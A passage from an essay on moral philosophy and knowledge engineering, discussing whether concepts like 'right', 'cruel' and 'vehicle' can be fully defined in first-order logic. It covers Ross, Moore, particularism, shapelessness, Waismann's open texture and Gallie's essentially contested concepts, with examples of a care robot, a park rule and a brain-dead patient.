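Permissible(a) ↔ ∀b (Alternative(b, a) → Balance(a) ≥ Balance(b))

This has the same form as the utilitarian definition, but Ross saw no general rules for working out the balance. He thought that some duties, such as keeping promises, usually outweigh the duty to do good, and that the duty not to injure people outweighs the duty to benefit them. Beyond that, he compared judging whether an act is right to judging how beautiful a poem is as a whole, which isn't done by adding up its good and bad lines.

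In the patient's case, the extra welfare counts in favour of hiding the medicine. Ross's duty not to lie may count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross traces that duty to two others. Lying injures the hearer, and it breaks an implicit promise, made by entering into conversation, to say what one really thinks. A robot that silently stirs a drug into soup hasn't said anything, so engineers would have to decide whether the second reason applies to it. Even if both reasons apply, Ross's list doesn't settle whether the difference between 6 and 8 is large enough to justify hiding the medicine. He thought that a gain of one unit in a thousand was too small to justify breaking a promise and that a much larger gain might be enough, but he gave no figure.

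One objection to Ross is that a theory without a formula is no use for deciding what to do. Ross replied that his rivals had the same problem. If several things are good in themselves, such as knowledge and pleasure, anyone who wants to produce the most good has to judge how much of one is worth how much of the other, without a principle to settle it. The patient's figures depend on such a judgement, because somebody must have weighed her health against her peace of mind before writing down 6 and 8. But the utilitarian needs this judgement only once, when setting the values, while Ross needs a new one whenever duties conflict, which makes a considerable difference to an engineer.

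### The open-question argument

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good" as "pleasant". His reasoning applies equally well to the claim that "right" means "produces the most welfare":

1. Suppose that the two expressions have the same meaning.
2. Then to ask whether an act that produces the most welfare is right is to ask whether an act that produces the most welfare produces the most welfare.
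3. Nobody who understands the second question can doubt the answer, but people who understand the first question can.
4. So the expressions do not have the same meaning.

A nurse can accept the figures 8 and 6 and understand every word of the utilitarian definition, yet still wonder whether hiding the medicine would be right. She might be wrong to hesitate, but she hasn't misunderstood what the word "right" means in English.

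Moore nevertheless defined "right" in the same book. He wrote that it "does and can mean nothing but 'cause of a good result'", and called the point demonstrably certain. Ross used Moore's own argument against him. He argued that when ordinary people say it is right to keep promises, they are not thinking about the total consequences, which they know little about. People also argue passionately about whether the right act is always the one with the best results, and nobody argues like that about a tautology. Moore had largely accepted this view by 1912, when he wrote in *Ethics* that if "duty" meant the same as producing the best results, it would be a mere tautology to say that we ought always to do so.

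Ross concluded that "right" is irreducible. He explained it as "morally obligatory" or "what ought to be done", but these are close to paraphrases. On his view, "right" would be a primitive term even in the ISO/IEC standard's narrower sense.

The argument proves less than Ross thought. A definition can be correct without being obvious to everyone who uses the word. Most English speakers can't state the rules they follow when choosing between "a" and "the", and they may doubt a correct statement of those rules when they first see it. Two expressions with different meanings can also refer to the same thing. People used the word "water" competently for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and they could sensibly have asked whether water contained hydrogen. That question was open to them even though water was already H₂O. A philosopher can therefore claim that being right is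 the same thing as producing the most welfare, while admitting that the words "right" and "produces the most welfare" differ in meaning.

This reply shows that such an identity is possible, but it gives no reason to believe in one. Chemists could begin with samples that everybody agreed were water. People agree about many right acts too, but they disagree about the cases that would test the theory, such as the patient's soup. Ross pointed out that checking conclusively, case by case, whether right acts always have the best consequences would mean tracing each act's effects into an unending future. Even a perfect match would not prove that being right and having the best consequences are the same property. A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, but having equal sides is a different property from having equal angles.

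Neither the argument nor the reply affects an engineer who only wants to stipulate a meaning. Moore distinguished between announcing how one will use a word, reporting how most people use it, and analysing the thing it stands for. A hospital may announce that RightAction means "produces the most welfare" in its records, and nobody can refute that. But a nurse who reads on a screen that hiding the medicine is a RightAction will be misled if she takes the label in its ordinary sense. Calling the class MostWelfare would avoid this without changing how the program works.

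### What makes an act right

Utilitarians can claim that promoting happiness makes acts right without claiming to define the word "right". Similarly, "because it saved her life" is a good answer to why it was right to pull a child out of a river, but it isn't a definition of "right". Mill wrote that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness, and Ross read this as a claim about what makes acts right. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, seems not to have decided whether he was making that kind of claim or defining the word.

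An "if and only if" axiom looks the same whether its terms are synonyms, they name the same property, or one property explains the other. Suppose, as in virtue ethics, that the right acts are exactly those a virtuous agent would do. Critics whom Kawall discusses point out that saving a drowning person still seems right because it saves a life, not because a virtuous agent would do it. Hursthouse can agree, since she doesn't try to reduce all moral concepts to virtue. The virtuous agent then looks more like a reliable guide to right acts than the source of their rightness. To record explanations, engineers would need a separate relation, such as makesRight(f, a), linking a feature f to the act a that it makes right.

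The standard that makes acts right may also be a poor guide to choosing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. A utilitarian hospital might therefore program its robots never to deceive patients, because robots estimate welfare badly and patients need to trust their food. With the figures 8 and 6, the hospital would have to admit that the robot acted wrongly when it left the medicine out of the soup, even though it followed the best rule available. The hospital's ontology would then need different names for the class of acts the robot may choose and the class of right acts, even though the hospital accepts only one moral theory.

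## Whether moral concepts follow a finite pattern

Moral particularists doubt even Ross's axiom that gratitude always counts in favour of returning a service. Jonathan Dancy, who has defended an especially radical form of particularism, holds that the same consideration can count for an act in one case, count against it in another and be irrelevant in a third, a view called holism about reasons. Generalists, by contrast, think that morality depends on principles. If the radical particularists are right, an engineer who tries to define "right" completely will never finish adding conditions.

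### A funny remark

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark is funny is often a reason to make it, but this depends on the context. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may defeat the reason, so that the humour doesn't count at all. A reason that is only outweighed still counts for something. The listeners' appreciation is an enabler, a background condition without which the humour would be no reason to speak. An overly gloomy mood is an intensifier, because it makes the humour a stronger reason than usual. Attenuators are conditions that make a reason weaker.

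Leaving out the intensifier, an engineer could write the example as a rule:

∀a (Funny(a) ∧ Appreciated(a) ∧ ¬Offensive(a) → CountsFor(humour, a))

If a remark is funny and not offensive, and its audience will appreciate it, then its humour counts in favour of making it.

Some philosophers, including Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz, would treat everything before the arrow as one large reason. On their view, Ann's reason is that the joke is funny, welcome and inoffensive, and this whole reason always counts in favour of telling it. One worry is that reasons this large would seldom recur from case to case. Another is that Ann seems to tell the joke simply because it is funny. A reasoner would draw the same conclusions from the rule on either view.

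In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) reports two more of the particularists' examples. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but when Tyler tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure supposedly counts against doing it. If I borrowed a book from you, that is usually a reason to return it to you, but supposedly it is no reason at all if you had stolen the book. Neither example is decisive. A utilitarian will say that Tyler's pleasure still counts in favour and that the cat's pain outweighs it. A generalist can say that the underlying reason to return a borrowed book is that it belongs to the lender, as borrowed books normally do.

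### Whether the list of exceptions ends

The rule about humour is plainly incomplete. If Ann is giving evidence in court, the humour of an answer may be no reason to give it. The exception for offensive remarks also has exceptions, because friends sometimes hold a dinner at which they insult the guest of honour for his own amusement. Generalists can leave some apparent exceptions out of the rule. If a joke would distract a surgeon during an operation, they can say that its humour is still a reason to tell it but the danger outweighs it.

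Generalists and particularists disagree about whether anyone could complete such a rule. Generalists think a finite list of conditions would complete it, even if nobody has found the list. Radical particularists think any finite list gets some possible case wrong. A finite list can cover infinitely many cases, since the single word "offensive" covers infinitely many possible remarks. But "offensive" is arguably an evaluative word, so a generalist who wants a rule in purely non-moral terms would have to replace it.

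Holism doesn't settle the dispute, because reasons could vary with context in a way that a finite rule describes. Pekka Väyrynen pointed this out, as did Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. The rule about humour, for example, makes humour a reason at one dinner and not at another, but if its conditions were the only ones that mattered, the rule would have no exceptions. McKeever and Ridge think Kant treated happiness this way. On their reading, the fact that an act would make somebody happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

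Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Nothing about reasons would require them to behave uniformly, so it would be a strange coincidence if all their variations fitted a short formula. McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same property as being non-malicious pleasure, it would be no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious. The reply works, but it assumes an identity that particularists reject. So holism alone doesn't settle whether moral concepts follow a finite pattern, and each side needs some other argument.

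Some particularists make a weaker claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of the principle that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Particularists hold that even when this principle gives the correct verdict, what determines the verdict is not the principle but the features of the case, such as the fact that the dead man was an aggressor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible version of the view allows that there may be some moral principles and denies only that moral thought depends on them. This version compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need. An engineer could accept all of this and keep looking for a full definition, because a robot might need principles.

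### Principles with a hedge

Instead of listing every exception, some philosophers build a general hedge into the principle. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" really means that if an act is a lie, "and that's it", then it is wrong:

∀a (Lie(a) ∧ ThatsIt(a) → Wrong(a))

"That's it" means that, given the facts, no other moral principle supersedes the one against lying. If a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, a principle about saving lives may supersede it. If it does, the condition fails and the axiom remains true. Holton combines this with a form of particularism, on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, an engineer can't define ThatsIt by listing the principles that might supersede the one against lying.

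Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose a broader hedge, that lying is wrong under normal or "privileged" conditions. This also covers cases where the usual objection to lying doesn't apply, even though no other principle overrides it, such as a game in which deceiving the other players is part of the fun. They compare moral principles to statements like "tigers have stripes", which is true even if a few tigers have none. Ravi Thakral develops the comparison by distinguishing how many exceptions such statements can have. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although a great many mosquitoes don't, while "in chess, bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions. Thakral's approach allows "stealing is wrong" to have many exceptions and "torturing babies for fun is wrong" to have none.

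These hedges help people, who can often tell when something unusual is going on, but they help an automated reasoner much less. In classical logic, a program can't conclude that a lie is wrong until somebody has recorded that nothing supersedes the principle, or that conditions are normal, and whoever records this has already made the difficult judgement. Default logics let a program assume normal conditions unless it has information to the contrary, but somebody still has to specify what would count as abnormal.

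### How reasons combine

Even with a complete list of reasons, someone still has to combine them to reach a verdict. Berker notes that particularists deny that any finite formula, additive or otherwise, describes how reasons combine. They also hold that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and against it in another. Berker argues that these two claims together leave particularists unable to explain what a reason is.

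One natural explanation is that a reason is a consideration that would settle the matter if it were the only one. If lying counts against an act in one particular case, then on this explanation lying would be wrong in any situation where nothing else mattered. That claim covers all such situations and doesn't depend on the original case, so lying must count against an act in every case, which contradicts holism.

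Another explanation is that an act would be less right without the reasons in its favour. Dancy's counterexample is an act done for a friend, where the friendship is part of what makes the act good. Doing the same thing for somebody who wasn't a friend might have been even better. The friendship would then be a reason for the act, even though the act would be more right without it.

A third explanation is that a reason for an act contributes to making it right. To test this, Berker gives each reason a number, positive if it counts for the act and negative if it counts against. With two reasons, r₁ and r₂, the simplest formula for the total support t is

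t = r₁ + r₂

If a remark's humour is worth 3 and the hurt it causes is worth −5, the total is −2, and the hurt has clearly counted against the remark. But suppose that the formula is

t = r₁ × r₂

If a remark is hurtful (−5) and also breaks a confidence (−3), the total is now +15. Two reasons against making the remark have combined into strong support for it, and it no longer makes sense to call them reasons against. Some non-additive formulas avoid this. Cubing r₁ before adding r₂, for example, changes how much r₁ matters but not its direction. But most possible ways of combining reasons don't preserve direction. Berker asks how particularists can know that the true one does, if they think nobody could write it down.

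Particularists might reply that people often know the direction of an effect without knowing a formula for it. Doctors knew that smoking more raised the risk of lung cancer before they could calculate by how much. But doctors had data, and particularists need some comparable ground for their confidence. Dancy has another reply, which distinguishes a reason that favours an action from one that makes the action right. Somebody may think "there is this reason for jumping; so I'll jump" without first concluding that she ought to jump. This may describe human deliberation well, but an engineer can't use it to derive a permissible act from a list of CountsFor records.

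Berker concludes that particularists haven't made their case by talking about reasons, and might do better to state their view without referring to reasons. He doesn't claim to have shown that morality has a finite pattern.

### Definitions that are true and useless

In one sense, nearly everyone in this debate accepts that there are exceptionless moral generalisations. Suppose that two nurses each hide medicine in a patient's soup, and that one acts wrongly and the other doesn't. There must be some other difference between the cases, perhaps in what the patients had agreed to. Philosophers express this by saying that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning that there can be no moral difference without a non-moral one:

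∀a ∀b (SameNonMoral(a, b) → (Wrong(a) ↔ Wrong(b)))

Here a and b range over actual and possible acts, and SameNonMoral means that the acts and their entire surroundings match in every non-moral respect.

The philosopher Frank Jackson used supervenience to construct a definition. Take every possible wrong act and describe it and its world completely in non-moral terms. Call these descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. Then

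Wrong(a) ↔ D₁(a) ∨ D₂(a) ∨ D₃(a) ∨ …

Suppose a list gives a complete non-moral description of every possible wrong act. Every wrong act then fits a description on the list. Any act that fits one must also be wrong, because two acts can't differ morally if they match in every non-moral respect. Jackson concluded that for every ethical predicate there is a purely descriptive one that applies to exactly the same things in every possible world. Brandom points out in *Jackson Week 6 notes* that the number of possible worlds is presumably not finite, which is why Jackson has to allow for an infinite list.

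No reasoner for first-order logic could use this definition, because a first-order formula has to be finite. A finite version would be little better. If only fifty yes-or-no features of an act mattered, there would still be 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion, and somebody would have to decide which were wrong before the program could classify anything.

The definition also explains nothing, because D₁ would include both the number of tiles on the kitchen floor and the fact that the nurse deceived the patient, without indicating which mattered. For these reasons, both generalists and particularists deny that such lists are moral principles. When generalists claim that wrongness has a pattern, they mean that some much shorter description picks out the same acts and mentions only what is relevant.

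### Cruelty and tin openers

John McDowell argued in 1981 that supervenience doesn't guarantee a shorter description. Suppose somebody describes many cruel acts in non-evaluative terms, such as who did what to whom and how much it hurt. McDowell thought there might be no way to pick out all and only the cruel acts in those terms. One might have to understand what cruelty is to see why the acts belong together. Simon Blackburn called this shapelessness.

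McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, offer a simpler example. Every tin opener is a physical object, "but their grouping escapes physics". A physicist who didn't know that people open tins could describe a hand-held blade and an electric machine atom by atom and still have no reason to put them in one class.

Philosophers call cruelty a thick concept because it seems both to describe an act and to evaluate it. "Courageous" and "generous" are also thick, while "right" and "wrong" are thin because they convey little about what the act was like. McDowell argued against a theory that Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* attributes to non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs. On this theory, a thick concept consists of a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and people can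 master the descriptive part on its own. If so, an engineer could write down the descriptive part of "cruel" and leave out the disapproval.

She might begin with this:

Cruel(a) ↔ KnowinglyCausesSuffering(a)

Suppose an engineer defines a cruel act as one that knowingly causes suffering. This definition covers dentistry and ending a love affair, which need not be cruel. The engineer can exclude them by adding "without good reason", but whether a reason is good is itself evaluative. The definition also leaves out some cruel acts. Mocking a grieving widow behind her back may be cruel even if she never hears of it.

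A few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail. The shapelessness thesis also has two versions that are easily confused. The weaker version is that the meaning of "cruel" includes no non-evaluative pattern. Cruel acts might still have such a pattern, which somebody could discover, as chemists discovered what water is. The stronger version is that there is no such pattern to discover. Only the stronger version rules out a correct full definition of cruelty in non-evaluative terms.

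The stronger version has little support. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know, to which he replies that it may equally not be, for all he knows. He also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not unique to values. Perhaps all pains have nothing in common except being pains, but this would have no dramatic consequences for the philosophy of mind. An engineer would have to make Pain a primitive class, like many others.

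### Learning a word from a few examples

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) gives the best-known argument that there must be a pattern. In its opening example, we learn that somebody broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge the act right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original judgement. New descriptive information changes the verdict at each stage. Particularists might take this as a case of exceptions to exceptions, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith ask how people could ever have learned to respond to such information.

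Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, a defence of particularism, reconstructs their argument in detail. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Supervenience guarantees that there are true conditionals linking descriptions to verdicts: if D₁, then the act is right; if D₂, then the act is right; and so on.
2. Either these conditionals follow some pattern at the descriptive level, or the connection between descriptions and verdicts is random.
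3. People are finite creatures who learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, and can then apply it to new cases.
4. They could not do this if the connection were random.
5. So right acts have some descriptive pattern in common.

A particularist might grant that right acts share a pattern but say that the pattern is being just or generous, rather than anything descriptive. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that justice and generosity also supervene on descriptive facts, and that people learn those words from a limited number of examples too. Their argument therefore applies to "cruel" as well as to "right".

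*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) collects several replies. Jay Garfield argues that if the pattern were simple enough for people to learn, somebody should have stated it by now. This reply is weak, since most English speakers can't state the rules they follow for "a" and "the".

A second reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. She proposed that people learn a concept through features that typical examples have, and that for most concepts no interesting feature belongs to every example. This gives particularists an alternative account of how people learn "cruel", from typical cases such as pulling the wings off flies. But people's slowness to identify penguins as birds doesn't show that birds have nothing in common, since penguins and robins share an ancestry and an anatomy that biologists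 can describe.

McDowell offers a third account, on which people who use a moral word correctly share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese onlookers may recognise this as an act of filial piety, while a foreigner who has watched several such dances and can describe what they have in common may still not understand why anyone calls them pious. Tsu is careful not to overstate what this proves. McDowell says only that there need not be a descriptive pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that there must be one, and they can agree that foreigners have to learn the local outlook before they can see it. But the fact that a foreigner can learn to recognise filial piety is not enough to establish their claim.

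Tsu also points out that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. He regards "either jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as something that all jade has in common. For a philosopher looking for a deep unity, that may be right. For an engineer, it is a perfectly good full definition:

Jade(x) ↔ Jadeite(x) ∨ Nephrite(x)

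If "cruel" covered twelve unrelated kinds of act, and somebody could describe each kind in non-evaluative terms, an ontology could define "cruel" by listing those descriptions. So particularists have to show that the list of kinds never ends, not just that the kinds are unrelated.

The fact that people have finite brains also doesn't guarantee that cruelty has a finite definition. A finite description could presumably capture how Ann's brain works, and so which acts she would call cruel, but it would include her mistakes. To get a definition of cruelty from it, somebody would have to pick out the judgements Ann makes when she sees a case properly, and "properly" is another evaluative word.

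McKeever and Ridge's version of the argument deals with this by considering an ideally wise person, who could judge reliably in a full range of new situations, rather than an ordinary one. They argue that nobody could do that unless a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons, with a finite number of enablers and defeaters that operate in regular ways. Critics reply that real moral wisdom doesn't extend so far. Even a very wise person may go wrong in utterly new circumstances, and perhaps in some of them nothing settles whether a word applies.

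This reply seems right, and it limits what any argument from learning can prove. People learn to use "cruel" and mostly agree about new cases that resemble the old ones, which would be very hard to explain if those cases had no pattern. But a pattern that covers the cases people ordinarily meet is enough to explain this. A full definition has to be correct for every possible case, and nobody has learned to judge all of those.

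### The class of cruel acts

If the strong version of shapelessness is true, no axiom can correctly define cruelty using a finite non-evaluative description. An ontology can still contain the class of cruel acts. On Väyrynen's definition, shapelessness means that no non-evaluative similarity unites all and only the cruel acts, so they can still share some features. For example, engineers could write that every cruel act has an agent. They could also define cruelty partly in moral terms, such as "causing suffering without good reason".

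The simplest arrangement is a primitive class with moral axioms, such as:

∀a (Cruel(a) → CountsAgainst(cruelty, a))

If a nurse records that leaving a frightened patient alone in the dark was cruel, every program with this axiom will derive that the cruelty counts against the act. As with any primitive class, someone has to make that record first. Engineers would need the same arrangement if cruelty had a pattern that nobody had found yet, so whether moral concepts are shapeless matters less to their work than to philosophy.

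Particularists disagree about whether they can accept the axiom. McNaughton and Rawling allow principles that link one moral concept to another, such as the principle that an act's being just is a reason in its favour. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that people who think thick concepts can't be split into a descriptive and an evaluative part must accept shapelessness, and with it a radical holism and particularism. If she is right, it is hard to keep the axiom while accepting that "cruel" is shapeless. Väyrynen denies that shapelessness has such far-reaching consequences, but elsewhere he raises a different doubt about the axiom. Calling something "lewd" may convey disapproval only because people who disapprove tend to use the word, not because disapproval is part of its meaning. If "cruel" works the same way, somebody could fully understand the word and still reject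 the axiom.

Dancy rejects nearly all such axioms because he thinks that "almost all the standard thick concepts" can count for an act in one case and against it in another. A cartoonist's cruel portrait of a dictator might be better for being cruel. Rebecca Stangl accepts such variation for virtues but not for vices. On her account, each virtue aims at some target, and a merciful act may be wrong partly because its mercy makes it miss the target of justice. A vice is a tendency to miss a target, so it always counts against an act. She could therefore keep the axiom about cruelty while dropping the one about mercy. She would then have to say that the portrait is good despite its cruelty, or that it isn't really cruel.

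Dancy concedes that there may be a "privileged few" reasons that always count the same way, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. An ontology that followed him could include an axiom that deliberately inflicting undeserved pain always counts against an act, with "undeserved" as another primitive term. But if the nurse recorded only that an act was cruel, the reasoner could not infer that anything counted against it, so she would have to record that separately for each act.

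## Unforeseen cases and disputed meanings

The Vienna Circle philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that most words for describing the world have "open texture", meaning that however carefully people define them, a case could arise where nothing settles whether the word applies. This matters in ethics because moral rules use many descriptive words, such as "dead" and "deceive". But people also disagree about cases that everybody foresaw. Patients have always refused medicine, for example, yet the two nurses still disagree about the care robot. The philosopher W. B. Gallie explained disputes like theirs differently. He thought that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that the people who use them properly will keep disputing what their proper use is.

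### A gigantic cat

Waismann introduced open texture in 1945 as an argument against verificationism. As Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, Waismann argued that no set of rules settles how to apply a descriptive word in every possible situation. He concluded that nobody can conclusively verify statements containing such words, so conclusive verification can't be the test of whether a statement has meaning. Suppose I say that there is a cat next door. I can look at the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. But if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, I wouldn't know whether to call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Nobody who taught me the word "cat" considered that question, and examining the animal more closely wouldn't answer it.

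J. L. Austin made the same point about a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. In such a case, he wrote, "we don't know what to say".

Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, defines open texture more exactly. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. His example, quoted from a dictionary, is "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Now one woman can produce the egg, another can carry the child and a third can bring it up, and the dictionary's author thinks it fruitless to ask which is the real mother. The school and the clinic that recorded Ann's family have the same problem, because their two relations, "has legal child" and "has genetic child", leave out a woman who carries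 another woman's child.

Waismann claimed open texture only for most empirical concepts, and he thought that mathematical concepts were closed. If you give the lengths of a triangle's three sides, nothing can turn up later that the description failed to cover. Shapiro thinks that the history of mathematics is less tidy. According to a formula named after Euler, a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) that has V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies

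V − E + F = 2

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a square picture frame with mitred corners, it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without deciding whether a picture frame was one. Some then excluded such "monsters", while others accepted them and looked for a more general theorem. Both groups learned something about geometry, and the definitions mathematicians eventually adopted seem to have no open texture left.

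Engineers can close a concept by decision too. In first-order logic, everything either belongs to a class or doesn't, so suppose they write:

Mother(x, y) ↔ GaveBirth(x, y)

If engineers define a child's mother as the person who gave birth to the child, a program with a record of the birth can identify the mother even in a case of surrogacy. The engineers chose this definition; they didn't discover who the real mother is. The words in the definition may also be unclear in new cases. If a technician one day opens an artificial womb to take out a baby, somebody will have to decide whether the technician gave birth.

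In *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, Ogleznev (2022) argues that open texture is part of the nature of empirical concepts and not just a result of the future being hard to predict. On his reading, people can always complete a definition for the purpose at hand, but they know in advance that another context could force them to revise it.

### Vagueness and missing facts

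A vague word has borderline cases. Some bridges are clearly safe, some are clearly unsafe, and others fall in between, with perhaps a 10% or 30% chance of collapse. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness. Officials could decide, for example, that a bridge is unsafe if its chance of collapse is above 10%. But he thought no rule could remedy open texture, which he described as "something like possibility of vagueness". Suppose inspectors later find a bridge that will certainly stand but has a new coating whose fumes may cause cancer decades later. Under the rule, this bridge is safe. But the officials were thinking only about collapse when they wrote the rule, and they may well change it.

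*Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* prefers Wittgenstein's treatment of open texture. It objects that Waismann was wrong to explain open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and that his notion of vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word is doubtful. Shapiro admits that, on some theories of vagueness, his own definition of open texture also covers ordinary borderline cases. He separates the two by how they arise, since cases of open texture are typically unforeseen. The distinction isn't sharp, but it matters in practice because officials can plan for bridges with a 9% or 11% chance of collapse but can't list cases that nobody has imagined.

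Open texture is easier to confuse with missing information, because a reasoner may respond to both in the same way. Under the open-world assumption, Hilltop's safety was unknown only because nobody had inspected it, and an inspector could find out. By contrast, when a ventilator first kept a patient's heart beating after her brain had permanently stopped working, her doctors could have known everything about her body and still had to decide whether to call her dead. Before ventilators, breathing, heartbeat and brain activity had always ended at nearly the same time, so nobody had needed to decide which of them mattered.

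If Dead is a primitive class in the hospital's ontology, the reasoner may be able to derive neither Dead(p) nor ¬Dead(p) for this patient, p. It will still derive

Dead(p) ∨ ¬Dead(p)

because classical logic accepts this for every statement. The result looks just as it would if a clerk had forgotten to enter a death certificate, so staff might order more tests when what they need is a decision. A program that makes the closed-world assumption does something worse. It concludes that she isn't dead, and so answers a serious moral question, on which the fate of her organs may depend, merely because a record is missing.

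### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart extended Waismann's idea of open texture to legal rules in 1961. His famous example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Cars and lorries belong to the core of the word "vehicle", while roller skates, toy trucks and motorised wheelchairs are in what Hart called its penumbra, where it is unclear whether the rule applies. Ogleznev points out that these cases are much less strange than Waismann's gigantic cat. People already know about roller skates, so some of Hart's examples are closer to vagueness than to open texture in Waismann's sense. Hart was also writing about how people apply rules, whereas Waismann was writing about language in general. Unlike a philosopher, a judge has to decide whether to fine the man on roller skates, even if the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle the case.

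Suppose the park's engineers want a program to apply the rule. They could adapt a definition that Ogleznev takes from the legal scholar Brian Bix, on which a vehicle is a mechanical device for transport that makes noise and pollutes the air:

Vehicle(x) ↔ TransportDevice(x) ∧ Noisy(x) ∧ Polluting(x)

This settles the wheelchair and the roller skates sensibly. But suppose somebody drives an electric car across the grass. It produces no exhaust, so the program derives that it isn't a vehicle. Because the logic is monotonic, the engineers have to replace the definition rather than just add an axiom that all electric cars are vehicles.

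This can happen even if the definition classified everything correctly when the engineers wrote it. A moral rule can go out of date in the same way. Engineers who define deception as making a false statement will have to reconsider that definition when a robot stirs medicine into someone's soup without saying anything.

### Who are the champions?

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) explained his idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, in which every team bowls at the same objects. One team specialises in speed, another in direction and others in height, swerve or spin. There are no scores or judges. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters say that is their own team. The supporters disagree about how much speed or direction should count, as well as about who plays best.

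Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life were concepts like this. He listed seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive: it credits somebody or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement is open, in that changing circumstances may modify it in ways nobody can predict.
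5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, has some appreciation of their criteria, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. The concept derives from an original exemplar whose authority every side accepts.
7. It is plausible that competition between the sides sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the last two to distinguish such concepts from confused ones. He admitted that none of his real examples met all seven perfectly, so a concept can fall a little short of the conditions and still be essentially contested.

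"A right" doesn't fit the first condition well, because a court that upholds Ann's right to her £100 isn't crediting her with an achievement. "Respect for rights" is a better candidate, since people praise countries that respect rights. "Right action" is clearly appraisive, but "achievement" is a strong word for an act that is merely permissible. The nurse who may sit with either of two lonely patients achieves nothing special by choosing one of them.

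Both terms meet the second condition reasonably well. A creditor's right combines claims, privileges, powers and immunities, and an act has consequences, a motive and a relation to earlier promises. Will theorists and interest theorists emphasise different features of a right, as the third condition requires, but right action meets that condition less easily. A strict utilitarian gives promises no weight of their own, rather than just ranking them below welfare, whereas even the fastest bowlers in Gallie's sport have to care a little about direction. His model therefore suits two followers of Ross who weigh a promise differently much better than it suits Ross's dispute with the utilitarians.

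Rights are open in Gallie's sense. Nobody who drafted a declaration of rights in the eighteenth century could have predicted arguments about disclosing one's HIV status on a dating app. Which acts are right also changes with circumstances, though a utilitarian will say that the standard for judging them stays the same. Whether the two terms meet the fifth condition depends largely on who is speaking. Philosophers use both terms against their opponents, and so may the two nurses, but Ann can demand her money without defending any theory of rights.

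The sixth condition, a founding example that all sides recognize, is the hardest for right action to meet because it has no such example. Christians look back to the life of Jesus, and many political movements that call themselves democratic claim inspiration from the French Revolution. Defenders of rights can at least point to a long tradition of declarations and court decisions. Gallie notes that moral philosophers often cite saints and acts of self-sacrifice, but Kant and the utilitarians didn't derive their theories from a shared example.

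On the seventh condition, competition has plausibly improved both debates. Will theorists answered the objection about enslavement with a better account of rights that nobody can waive, and Ross developed his list of duties by arguing against his rivals. Nobody can show that competition produces the best possible development, but Gallie asks only that the claim be plausible.

"A right" thus falls short mainly on the first condition and "right action" mainly on the sixth. Gallie didn't check either term against the conditions himself. He dismissed the "cause of right" as hopelessly vague, and left his readers to decide whether central ethical concepts such as duty are contested. But he raised a problem for philosophers who think they aren't. Most people would agree that your duty depends at least partly on what any rational person would do in a similar situation. A doctor with one free bed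 might believe that justice means rewarding merit, while her colleague believes that it means guaranteeing everyone a decent life. If the doctor's view of justice counts as part of her situation, the standard requires only that people who share her view act as she does, which is trivial. If it doesn't, nobody can apply the standard, because rational people with different views of justice would give the bed to different patients.

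### Disagreement about clear cases

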